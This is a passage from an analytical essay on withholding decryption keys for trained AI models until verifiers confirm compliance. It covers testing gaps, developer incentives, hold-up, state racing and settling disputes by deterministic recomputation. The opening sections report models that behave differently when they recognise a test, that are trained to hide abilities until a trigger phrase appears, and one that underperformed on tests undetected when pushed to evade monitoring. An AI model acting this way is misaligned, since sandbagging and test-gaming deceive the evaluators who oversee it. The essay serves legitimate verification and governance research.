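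Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in similar situations with real users. Telling a model what the test was for changed the results significantly, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Under key withholding, a model that misread the purpose of a test could stay locked even though it would have behaved well in use.

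For a score limit, what matters is the size of the difference between tests and use. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give a hypothetical example in which a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests and the rule allows 10 per cent. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, then

$$P_{\text{use}} = P_{\text{test}} + 0.20 = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$$

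and the verifier releases a model that breaks the limit by a wide margin. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 5 per cent more precisely. The verifier has to compare test-like settings with realistic ones.

A locked model is harder to test because it has no real users yet. The verifier could replay conversations that people had with an earlier model and let the locked model continue them. But Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected the results after another model had rewritten the last nine messages.

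A test program inside the protected hardware can have direct access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators seldom get. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made it behave in the test as it did with real users. The verifier could try the same on a locked model if the developer approved the code.

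A developer might also train a model to underperform. It could teach the model to hide an ability until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, then use the phrase once it has the key. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. The training transcript might reveal such training, but searching it without exposing the developer's secrets is also hard.

Some evidence suggests that current models could conceal an ability without being detected. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitoring, it could underperform in tests unnoticed. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored ordinary use of Claude Mythos 5.1, but OpenAI's result shows that monitoring can miss it.

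A test may produce no verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The rule for releasing the key has to cover that outcome as well as a pass or a fail.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and later changes

A low score may also mean that the tester used the wrong prompts. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Good testers therefore try many prompts and give the model tools. They may also fine-tune a copy (train it a little further) to bring out abilities the original doesn't readily show.

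All of this can be done on locked hardware, but more slowly. The developer has to approve each new test program, and the machine has to wipe any fine-tuned copies afterwards. A sealed machine also can't connect to the open internet, so the verifier would have to build imitation websites for a model meant to work online, which might make it easier for the model to recognise the test.

Test results can also become outdated after release. A developer with readable weights could fine-tune the model the next day, and the certificate would no longer describe the model in use. Approved devices could refuse altered weights, but this check would not detect a better search tool or a new way of combining several copies of the model, because neither changes the weights or their hash. If a device's licence to use the key expired every 30 days, the verifier could require a new test with current tools before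 renewing it.

### How much access the developer gets

Developers normally improve a model by running it, studying what goes wrong and training it further. A complete lock prevents this because the developer receives only a score and has to guess why a model failed. The developer also can't fix ordinary faults while it waits. The advantage is that the verifier has very little output to monitor.

With supervised access, the developer's engineers could run approved programs on the locked model and read a limited amount of output. No published design appears to cover this, but the private-testing pilots used some of the necessary methods. In both pilots, people wrote code against a mock version of the model or data, and the real code ran only after both sides had approved it. If every approval took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, 50 experiments a day would take more than 23 hours to approve,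 so the parties would have to approve a standard set of debugging tools in advance.

They would also need to limit output because of the risk of distillation. One option is to allow about as much text as people can read. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a hundred engineers could read 360 million words in 30 days. That is less than a tenth of the roughly four billion words that a channel of ten kilobytes per second could carry in that time. This limit would slow distillation, but the output might still be enough to train a model for a narrow task.

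A limit on the volume of output doesn't prevent the developer from using the model for real work. A few pages could describe a better training method or a serious flaw in widely used software. The verifier would have to monitor what the engineers asked as well as how much they read, and their questions might reveal the developer's plans. A national regulator could probably do this monitoring under confidentiality rules. Rival states might prefer the complete lock, at least for the models they feared most.

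Any repair that changes the weights produces a new model with a new hash, which must be tested again. Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Trask and colleagues recall that one leading AI company tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best result. If a model that should fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 27 such versions passes is $1 - 0.95^{27}$, or about 75 per cent. If each version had to pass two independent sets of questions, the chance would fall to about 7 per cent.

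## Why a withheld key gives the developer a reason to cooperate

Even imperfect checks can give a developer reason to follow the rules if it has enough to lose. Under ordinary law, a developer that breaks the rules risks a fine. When a verifier withholds the key, the developer risks losing all use of the model, which is usually worth far more than the fine.

### The developer's choice

The model below illustrates the difference with invented figures, in millions of dollars.

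| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | Value of using a compliant model (say, 60 a month for a year) | 720 |
| $g$ | Extra gain from breaking the rule | 100 |
| $c$ | Cost of complying | 20 |
| $q$ | Chance that the checks catch a violation | To be found |
| $r$ | Chance of a false alarm | 0 at first, then 5% |
| $F$ | Fine | 0 or 50 |

With no false alarms, a developer that complies ends up with $V - c$, or 700. A developer that breaks the rule gets $V + g$ if it escapes detection. If the verifier catches it, it gets no key and pays the fine. Compliance therefore pays when

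$$V - c \;\ge\; (1-q)(V+g) - qF, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q\,(V + g + F) \;\ge\; g + c$$

With the lock and no fine, $q$ must be at least $120/820$, or about 15 per cent.

If a fine of 50 replaces the lock, a developer that gets caught keeps the model and pays the fine, so the condition becomes $qF \ge g + c$. Even a developer that is certain to be caught would pay 50 to gain 120, so no detection rate is high enough to deter it. At 15 per cent detection, the fine would have to be about 820. The lock has the same effect as that fine, and nobody has to collect the money. Adding the fine of 50 to the lock lowers the required detection rate only from 15 to 14 per cent.

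Economists have long used inequalities like this to study compliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies one to data protection, and gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80 per cent of the faults in those 8. The auditor has a 32 per cent chance of catching a particular fault in one audit and a 69 per cent chance over three annual audits. A verifier that releases a readable key after one round of checks has only the 32 per cent chance, though that would be enough in the example above.

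False alarms weaken the incentive because an honest developer may lose its model too. If a false alarm costs the developer $V$ and any fine, the condition becomes

$$q\,(V + g + F) \;\ge\; g + c + r\,(V + F)$$

With $r$ at 5 per cent and no fine, the required detection rate rises to $156/820$, or about 19 per cent. By the same formula, a stricter test in this example weakens the developer's incentive to comply unless each extra percentage point of false alarms brings at least 0.88 of a point of extra detection.

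The result depends heavily on what the model is worth:

| Value of access, $V$ | Detection needed, no false alarms | Detection needed, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | Impossible |
| 100 | 60% | 63% |
| 300 | 30% | 34% |
| 720 | 15% | 19% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 10% |

The table uses a gain from cheating of 100 throughout, which may overstate how well the lock works. If breaking the rule doubled the model's value, so that $g$ was also 720, the required detection rate would be 51 per cent even without false alarms. The lock therefore works best for rules that the developer would gain little by breaking, relative to the model's value, such as a ban on certain training data. A cap on the model's abilities is harder to enforce this way, because those abilities may be most of what the developer wants.

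### Why the cost of training drops out

The cost of training doesn't appear in these formulas because the developer pays it whether it complies or cheats. It also can't be recovered by any decision made after training ends. A developer that spent 120 million on a model has little reason to cooperate with the verifier if a competitor then releases a better one for free, but a developer that spent 10 million on a model that turned out to be worth 720 million has a strong reason to cooperate.

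The cost of false alarms does affect whether anyone trains the model at all. A developer that plans to comply will expect to earn $(1-r)V - c$ before training costs, which is 700 million with perfect checks and 664 million with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. A training run costing 680 million would therefore go ahead only if the checks were perfect. A company that had borrowed the money might be deterred more easily, since a single false alarm could bankrupt it.

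A developer waiting for access worth 720 million has a reason to help with the checks by finding a missing checkpoint and sending engineers to explain it, but the same money also gives it a reason to forge the checkpoint or bribe the inspector.

### How many checks would be enough

The closest published analysis of these incentives comes from blockchain research. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, study a system that pays people to train models. A trainer can cheat by skipping part of the work, and a verifier re-runs a random sample of stages before the system pays. If trainers don't have to race each other for the reward, a trainer's expected profit is

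$$u(\rho) = \big[\,Q(\rho) - \gamma\,(1 - Q(\rho))\,\big]R - \rho M$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the training done honestly, $Q(\rho)$ is the chance of passing, $R$ is the reward, $M$ is the cost of doing all the work, and $\gamma R$ is the penalty. The reward has the same role as access to the model in the example above, because a trainer caught cheating doesn't get it.

Zhao and colleagues aim to make cheating unprofitable rather than to catch every cheat, and they prove that this takes few checks. By their formulas, 16 checks are enough to guarantee honesty without any penalty when training has 1,000 stages, the reward is twice the training cost and everyone trusts the verifier. If there is a penalty equal to the reward, one check is enough. They tested the system on small image-recognition models with one graphics card. When each verifier re-ran 50 of the 1,000 stages, the system caught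 almost all the partial cheats, and each verifier used about 6 per cent as much computation as the training itself.

A few random checks are enough to deter someone from skipping work, because skipping 1 per cent of the work saves only 1 per cent of the cost. Anyone who wants to save a lot has to skip a lot, and the checks will probably find it. But a developer that breaks a rule by splicing a forbidden training run into a permitted one may need only one false segment to get the whole gain of 100 million. If the transcript has 10,000 segments, 16 random checks have a 0.16 per cent chance of finding that segment.

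The general approach still helps, because a chance of detection far below certainty can deter a developer. To reach the 15 per cent chance in the example, a verifier has to re-run about 1,460 of the 10,000 segments, compared with 9,500 for a 95 per cent chance. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, those numbers fall to 16 and 300.

But a 15 per cent detection rate means that 85 per cent of violators get their key. The verifier would also be relying on developers to make the same calculation with the same figures, and to believe that the checks are as good as they are. That may be acceptable for an ordinary business rule, but the verifier should aim for a much higher detection rate when the rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

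Zhao and colleagues also assume that honest work always passes. They fix the random seed in advance so that a re-run should give exactly the same result, but tests of a finished model's behaviour will always produce some false alarms. The proofs also do not cover collusion between the trainer and the verifier.

Another difficulty, called the Verifier's Dilemma, is that if checks are good enough to stop anyone cheating, and checking costs money, a verifier does best by reporting success without looking. The proposed remedy is to have the trainer plant harmless "flags", which are stages trained with a different agreed seed, and to pay the verifier for each one it finds. A regulator isn't usually paid by results, but an inspectorate that has found nothing for five years may well check less carefully or lose its budget. Planted flags would show whether it was still checking properly.

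In *SEDULity*, Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025) criticise the scheme because trainers compete to finish the same task first, which wastes most of their work and tempts slower ones to cheat. Their alternative gives each trainer part of the work and a chance of a reward, and they prove that, with suitable settings, honest training earns trainers the most. With key withholding, the verifier offers no prize for speed, but developers still race each other to market, which creates a similar temptation to cheat.

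At least one training run has used incentives of this kind. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on computers the organisers did not control. Contributors generated the model's practice answers in batches, and a verifier could check their work up to 100 times faster than they produced it. They earned rewards for valid batches and incurred penalties for invalid ones. Since they couldn't tell which batches the verifier would sample, they had a reason to do all of them properly.

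### When the verifier uses the key as leverage

We have assumed so far that the verifier releases the key when the checks pass. But the verifier could engage in what economists call hold-up, withholding the key until it gets something else, such as a fee, free use of the model or a concession in an unrelated dispute.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the example of a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of a press $5,500 a day, which just covers the running costs of $1,500 and the cost of buying the press. The only other publisher nearby would pay $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment to just over $3,500. The owner will accept because the alternatives are worse, and will lose almost $2,000 a day.

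The developer of a locked model is in a weaker position than the owner of the press because it has no equivalent of a second publisher to turn to. Only the verifier has the key, and the encrypted file is worthless without it. In the example above, the verifier could in principle demand nearly all of the 720 million.

A clear contract doesn't fully prevent this. Klein and colleagues point out that the threat of delay during a lawsuit can be an effective bargaining tool even for the side that would lose. Some excuses are also hard to disprove. In their example, the owner of a printing press might claim a breakdown to get more money from the publisher. A verifier could claim that it needed to repeat a test or that one of its key holders was unavailable.

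Most contracts also have gaps. Hart's revised Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. The contract requires pure coal, but nobody thought to mention ash. Ten years later ash turns out to matter, and the mine can charge a high price for cleaner coal because it has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Under key withholding, that right would belong to whoever controls the key. If someone invented a worrying new test after training began, and the agreement didn't mention it, the verifier could refuse to release the key until the model passed.

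Hart assumes that the power plant's owner expects this. To avoid depending on one mine, the owner may build halfway between several and pay more for transport. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, the two sides bargain to an efficient deal once the investment is made, but each invests the wrong amount beforehand because it knows the other will take part of the return.

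Suppose the developer in the example expects to give up half the model's value to get the key. The detection rate needed to make the developer comply rises only from 15 to 17 per cent, but the most it would spend on training falls from 700 million to 340 million. Hold-up therefore discourages training much more than it encourages cheating. Some developers would train smaller models or move to a country that didn't require the lock.

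Hart's power plant could protect itself by buying the mine. The equivalent here would be for the developer to take over the key, which would defeat the purpose, but some other remedies carry over:

- **Fewer gaps.** The policy that both sides sign before training can state that anything it doesn't mention is no ground for refusal. The price is that the verifier can't respond to a danger that nobody foresaw.
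- **Payment in advance.** Hart notes that the mine could pay the plant to build next door, as compensation for its later bargaining power. A government could similarly pay part of the cost of training.
- **Control that depends on results.** Hart cites research on venture capital contracts, which often give investors more control if a company's earnings fall below a set level and give control back to the founder if it does well. Key withholding could follow the same pattern, with the right to the key passing automatically to the developer when agreed results come in.
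- **Something for the verifier to lose.** Klein and colleagues mention bonds, arbitration and the loss of future business. A regulator that extorts one company will find the next one less willing to train there.

Splitting the key also helps, but it has its own risks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips that stop working unless several states sign regular updates. Aarne and Petrie warn that if every state must sign, one could extract excessive concessions by refusing. They suggest that a majority could keep the current rules in force during a disagreement. With only three states, however, two could join against the third, perhaps to make it share its technology. They add that some people might welcome this leverage if it were used to demand more safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

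The economic theory fits a national regulator better than a rival state. In Grossman and Hart's model, both sides want a deal and argue only about how to divide the gains. A rival state might prefer no deal. If it expected to lose a billion dollars' worth of security when the developer got the AI model, it would refuse to sell the key for 720 million dollars, the most the developer would pay.

### Two states in a race

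For rival states, the more important choice may be whether to stay in the agreement at all. Aarne and Petrie model this as a race between two of them. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning a race for AI dominance is worth $U(W)$. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability $P(\text{doom})$ if they race. The state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability $P(W|D)$, provided there is no catastrophe. Neither gains by breaking it as long as

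$$U(W)\,\big(1 - P(\text{doom})\big)\,P(W|D) \;<\; 1$$

With $U(W) = 1.5$ and $P(\text{doom}) = 0.1$, the agreement is stable if $P(W|D)$, a state's chance of winning if it breaks the agreement, is below $1/(1.5 \times 0.9)$, or about 0.74. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to 0.56, which a state with a modest head start might well exceed.

The appendix containing this model mistakenly gives $P(\text{doom}) > 1/U(W)$ as the condition under which breaking the agreement is never worthwhile, however high the chance of winning. Setting $P(W|D)$ to 1 in the appendix's inequality gives $P(\text{doom}) > 1 - 1/U(W)$ instead. With $U(W) = 1.5$, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 33 per cent, not 67. The 0.74 figure is correct.

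A more serious weakness is the assumption that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic and that correcting it could make breaking the agreement more tempting. They defend the 10 per cent risk by citing a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. They argue that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the average future.

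Detection matters because it limits the head start. If the other state notices at once and joins the race, $P(W|D)$ stays close to 0.5. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based only on verification would probably be more stable than hardware-enforced ones, which counts against key withholding. A state that found a secret way around the enforcement could race while its rival's chips were still bound by the rules. Under key withholding, the rival could train a model in response but not decrypt it. The agreement would need an emergency procedure for releasing keys, which states could abuse.

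*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the cost of monitoring and the passage of time. In its model, a leading and a following country agree to pause AI development, and the agreement can last while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. But both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it could catch up. The follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it started when the pause began, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. More monitoring is then needed because the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it means the agreement can't work even at the start.

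Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a detection rate high enough to deter cheating in the first year of an agreement may be too low by the third.

### When the incentive fails

The calculation for a single developer assumes that it can't use the model without the key. Suppose instead that it has a chance $s$ of getting a usable copy some other way, for instance from a stolen checkpoint, and that this copy is worth as much as the original. With no fine and no false alarms, the condition becomes

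$$q\,(1-s)\,(V+g) \;\ge\; g + c$$

If $s$ is 50 per cent, the required detection rate doubles to 29 per cent. If $s$ is above about 85 per cent, no detection rate is enough. A company would be easier to deter than these figures suggest, because it would struggle to sell a model it wasn't supposed to have, but a state's intelligence service wouldn't have that problem.

A developer could also get around the lock by training the model it wants on unlocked hardware and submitting only a harmless one for inspection. If the verifier found out in time, it could keep the harmless model locked as a punishment, but the developer would still have the other model. Aarne and Petrie describe a related trick in which a government falsely claims that some of its chips have gone missing. It can then try to break any locks on those chips without inspectors present.

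Withholding the key also gives the developer little reason to cooperate when $V$ is small, as it might be for an experimental model or one that competitors have overtaken. The developer may then decide that the checks are more trouble than the key is worth and abandon the model. The abandoned model does no harm if it stays encrypted, but the verifier may never learn what the developer was doing.

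Finally, a state may care more about keeping AI from its rival than about using its own. Suppose its own model is worth 200 million to it, but the rival's model would do it 500 million of damage. If any dispute blocks both keys, the state gains 300 million by starting one. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse version of this problem for their chip updates, in which a state that has secretly freed its own chips refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. The parties could reduce the temptation by ensuring that a dispute over one model never delays the key to another. But then a state that unfairly withheld its rival's key would no longer risk having its own withheld in return.

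## Settling a disagreement over a failed check

A failed check shows a mismatch, such as different weights after a re-run, a missing record or a score over the limit, but it doesn't show the cause. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the MIRI working paper on network taps, lists deliberate cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray and a misjudgement by the checking software among the possible causes of the same mismatch.

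When most developers are honest, even good checks can raise more false alarms than correct ones. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 1,000 models break a rule, and the checks fail 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. The checks would then fail 40 models that broke the rule and about 48 that didn't. A verifier that treated every failure as cheating would be wrong more than half the time.

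| Cause | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical differences | Two kinds of chip add the same numbers in a different order | Re-running the work on the same kind of chip |
| Missing or corrupted records | A disk with a checkpoint on it fails | A second copy, or rebuilding the file and comparing its hash |
| Wrong classification | The verifier mistakes ordinary use of a model for undeclared training | Replaying the job |
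| Unclear rule | A cap on computation doesn't mention the computation that produced the training data | A ruling on what the text means |
| Refusal to reveal secrets | The developer won't show its training code | Running the check on isolated machines |
| Violation | The weights come from undeclared data | Evidence that excludes the other causes |

### Why two honest computers can disagree

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Take a machine that keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

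$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \;\to\; 100 + 0.4 \;\to\; 100$$

$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \;\to\; 100 + 0.8 \;\to\; 101$$

Adding from left to right, the machine rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and loses both small numbers. In the other order, it adds the small numbers first, and their sum is large enough to affect the rounded result. The machine is working correctly in both cases.

An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the order of addition as the main reason two correct programs give different results. On some systems, even a driver update can change the last digits of a result.

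These differences can grow. Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests processed together. If a rule set a maximum score of 40 per cent, the same model might pass on one set-up and fail on another. The parties therefore need to agree on a test's hardware and settings as well as its questions.

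The differences are also more predictable than they look. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran trained models on NVIDIA chips with ordinary software and got identical results every time, as long as the chip model, software versions, number format, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. Two chips of the same model also gave identical results. The exceptions came from programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. One AI model's results varied with such a program but were stable with a different one.

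Cankaya, who also wrote the MIRI working paper, then built software that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. It reproduced a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, bit for bit. If the settings were recorded, a developer could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. But the experiments only covered running models, and training them involves many more operations and usually many more chips.

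Developers can also make training repeatable. Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, according to Baker and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4's training software gives the same bits each time. Fixing the order of addition has reduced speed by up to 20 per cent in some systems, though Cankaya notes that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead. If the parties require such software before training starts, they can probably avoid most disputes about rounding, at least when the verifier re-runs the work on the same kind of chip.

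### Matching results across different chips

A verifier may not have the same chips as the trainer, or may not trust those chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for two parties to get identical weights when they train on different chips.

In their method, the developer calculates with 64-bit numbers, which have more digits than it needs, and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between chips usually affect only the extra digits, so rounding removes them. Rounding fails when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded whenever a value is close to a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice. The auditor rounds all other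 values as usual.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition model with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. The weights matched exactly for every pairing of three NVIDIA chips: the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per training step, but nobody can tell in advance which values will need them, so the developer has to store a log for every value. For GPT-2, the log took up about 18 megabytes per step after compression. A million steps would take up about 18 terabytes, and GPT-2 is some 3,500 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Large models also normally train with 16-bit or smaller numbers, and the method would require a more precise and slower format.

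A developer could try to misuse the log by choosing rounding directions that produce the model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the developer little freedom, because every model it could produce this way still comes from the agreed data and settings.

The alternative is to accept small differences. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, measured how much the results of each operation in a model normally differ across four types of chip, and used those measurements as limits. Honest runs never exceeded the limits, and all deliberate attempts to change a model's answer while staying within them failed. Limits based on the largest theoretically possible rounding error were 100 to 1,000 times looser for language models, and let through up to 2.4 per cent of attacks on an 8-billion-weight model.

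TAO added only 0.3 per cent to that model's response time, but it checks single answers. Small differences matter more in training because each step starts from the result of the one before. Yang and colleagues cite research in which differences this small between two otherwise identical training runs led to meaningfully different models. A tolerance can therefore work for one step or a short stretch of training, but not for a whole run.

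### Finding the step where two records part

Once all machines that run the computation honestly get the same result, two parties with different results can find out who is wrong without a referee repeating the whole computation. They use bisection, which repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation.

Suppose a training run has 1,048,576 steps, both parties start from the same weights, and their records first differ at step 700,000. They compare hashes of the weights halfway through, after step 524,288. The hashes match, so the disagreement begins in the second half. Next they compare hashes after step 786,432. These differ, so the disagreement begins between those two points. Since 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$, halving the range 20 times leaves a single step, which both parties started with the same weights but finished with different ones. The referee recomputes that step to see whose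 result is wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues use this procedure with a judge who can do only a small amount of computation. The judge can penalise the developer for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm. A developer that refuses to supply a hash in time fails the audit. The procedure protects both sides, because a verifier that invented a mismatch to keep a model locked would have to defend a specific calculation to the judge.

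In their scheme, the auditor repeats the entire training run. Under key withholding, the verifier would have re-run only a sample, so the dispute would start with one segment. If the run had 10,000 segments, each would contain about 105 steps, and seven halvings would be enough to find the disputed step. The developer would have to supply hashes for the steps inside the segment, which it probably didn't record during training. An honest developer can re-run the segment to get them, but a dishonest one has to invent at least one step that doesn't follow from the one before, and bisection leads the referee to that step.

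### Verde

Rerunning a single training step of a large model is still a lot of work for a referee. It also requires all the weights, which the developer wants to keep secret. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute further, to one operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication.

In the first phase, the parties look for the disputed step. They send up to about 100 hashes per round, because a few rounds with many hashes take less time than many rounds with one hash each. With 102 hashes per round, three rounds would cover the 1,048,576 steps. Between rounds, each party re-runs the disputed stretch and records hashes at shorter intervals. If a party saved 100 checkpoints during training, it repeats about 1 per cent of the run in total. With 20 checkpoints, it repeats about 5 per cent but needs a fifth of the storage.

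In the second phase, the parties list every operation in the step, with hashes of what went in and what came out. The referee finds the first entry that differs:

- If the parties disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the agreed design of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the earlier operation or checkpoint that it came from, where their hashes still matched.
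- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee performs the operation.

Only the last case needs significant computation, roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee may handle only tens of megabytes of data, so it sees very little of the model.

Verde works only if every honest party gets exactly the same bits, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that performs additions in the same order on every chip. The developer must use it for the original training run too, or the hashes won't match later. With RepOps, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67 per cent longer on an A100 chip and 374 per cent longer on a T4, which has less memory. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model took 126 per cent longer. A 67 per cent slowdown would have stretched Meta's 54 days of training to 90. The library works only on single chips with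 32-bit numbers and has yet to be extended to large clusters.

This overhead comes mainly from making different types of chip produce the same results. DeepSeek's software suggests that repeatable training on one type of chip adds much less overhead, so it would be more practical for the referee to use the same type of chip as the developer. The referee wouldn't have to trust the chip completely, since it could run the one disputed operation on an ordinary processor with software like Cankaya's.

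Verde guarantees the right answer only if at least one of the parties is honest. Otherwise, the referee can accept a false result. If an inspector takes a bribe to report the developer's own figures, the two records match and no dispute starts. This risk is probably greater with a national regulator than with two rivals, and a third party that re-runs some of the same segments would reduce it.

### When the record is damaged or secret

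A hardware error during training can look like tampering. If a cosmic ray flips one bit in a chip's memory, the altered number goes into the next checkpoint, and a correct re-run gives a different result. Bisection will locate that operation and show that the developer's record is wrong, just as it would if an engineer had edited the weights by hand.

Baker and colleagues cite two studies of such memory errors. One found at most one error per billion device-hours, and the other found at most thirty. Meta's run used 16,000 chips for a total of about 21 million device-hours, so even at the higher rate it would have averaged less than one error. The studies date from 2011 and 2015, though, and today's chips may have different error rates. The size of the change can suggest, but not prove, whether it was an accident, since a cosmic ray usually alters a bit or two and planting a hidden behaviour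 would probably take changes to many weights.

Missing records need a stricter rule, because a developer could otherwise escape blame by deleting an incriminating file. In the MIRI working paper, a developer that can't produce data matching a published hash fails the challenge outright. An honest developer can protect itself by keeping a second copy. If its training is repeatable, it can also rebuild a lost checkpoint from an earlier one and use the published hash to confirm that the rebuilt file is identical to the original.

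A developer may also have good reasons for refusing to hand something over. Its data might include medical records or classified intelligence, and Baker and colleagues point out that even storing such data could conflict with privacy law. They note that verifiers can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear inspections, or make the refusal itself an offence. Either response seems fair only if the verifier has offered a way to run the check without seeing the secret. The isolated computers in the MIRI design would make this possible, and in a dispute they could release only the hashes of the suspicious data.

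### What recomputation can't settle

Recomputation can show that the declared code and data produced the declared weights, but not whether that code and data complied with the rules. If a developer trained on a million books without permission and declared all of them, every hash would match, but a court might still have to decide whether the training was lawful.

Some disputes are about what a job was for. Baker and colleagues warn that the distinction between training a model and using one is too coarse for most rules, because developers increasingly use models to write training data. A verifier that saw thousands of chips generating text might classify the work as customer service or as part of an undeclared training run. The MIRI working paper describes a demonstration in which an AI agent made this kind of classification from readings such as power and memory use. The agent also gave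 its confidence and reasons, which would help a developer contest the result. Replaying the job can show what the chips computed, but someone has to trace where the text went afterwards.

In other cases, the two sides agree on the facts but not on what the rule means. Suppose a rule caps training at $10^{26}$ operations, and a developer used $0.9 \times 10^{26}$ to train a model and $0.2 \times 10^{26}$ to generate its training data. The model complies if the rule counts only training, but not if it also counts data generation. The party with the key shouldn't decide this alone, because of the risk of hold-up. Petrie and Aarne would let a FlexHEG device accept new rules only if agreed parties approve them, and interpretations could require the same approval. The parties could then settle the meaning for future models and give the developer the benefit of the doubt on this one, unless the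 model looked dangerous.

Disagreements over whether a model is safe are even harder to settle, because two evaluators can reproduce every answer it gave, bit for bit, and still disagree about whether those answers would help someone build a weapon.

### From a repeat test to an on-site inspection

The MIRI working paper describes two ways of mishandling doubtful results. The checks lose much of their deterrent effect if a developer can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but a verifier who treats every bug as a violation will raise false alarms that soon destroy the agreement. The paper cites the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as its example of where ambiguous technical evidence can lead.

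One proposal is for the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms it typically produces. If ordinary errors averaged 2 in every 1,000 checks, a developer would have only about a one in 900 chance of getting 8 or more in 1,000 checks through bad luck. But a spliced transcript may cause only a single mismatch, so every mismatch needs an explanation, even when the error rate is normal.

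The paper also calls for a procedure that increases disclosure in stages until it identifies either a technical error or malice, but it does not specify the stages. Baker and colleagues propose a sequence of steps for ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification. Arms-control treaties have often used standing commissions of experts for this. A developer might immediately explain that it replaced a failed server on the day in question, and the verifier could check this against the maintenance records.

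Repeating the test is the next cheapest response. In the example with 1,000 models, a second, independent test would fail 80 per cent of the rule-breakers that failed the first test and 5 per cent of the other models that did. That leaves 32 models that broke the rule and about 2 that didn't, so a model that failed both tests would have a 93 per cent chance of having broken the rule. But a repeat test helps only if chance caused the first false alarm. If a difference between two types of chip caused it, the false alarm will recur however often the verifier repeats the test. For tests of a model's behaviour, the parties should also agree to pool the results, so that the developer can't keep only its best score.

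The verifier can then widen the sample, starting with the segments on either side of the mismatch. If 1 of 300 randomly chosen segments failed, as many as 1.6 per cent of all segments could be false (at 95 per cent confidence). If another 1,200 randomly chosen segments passed, that figure would fall to about 0.3 per cent. Baker and colleagues would accept a higher cost for this focused investigation than for routine checks, and they see a benefit in the cost because it gives developers a reason to keep their records in order.

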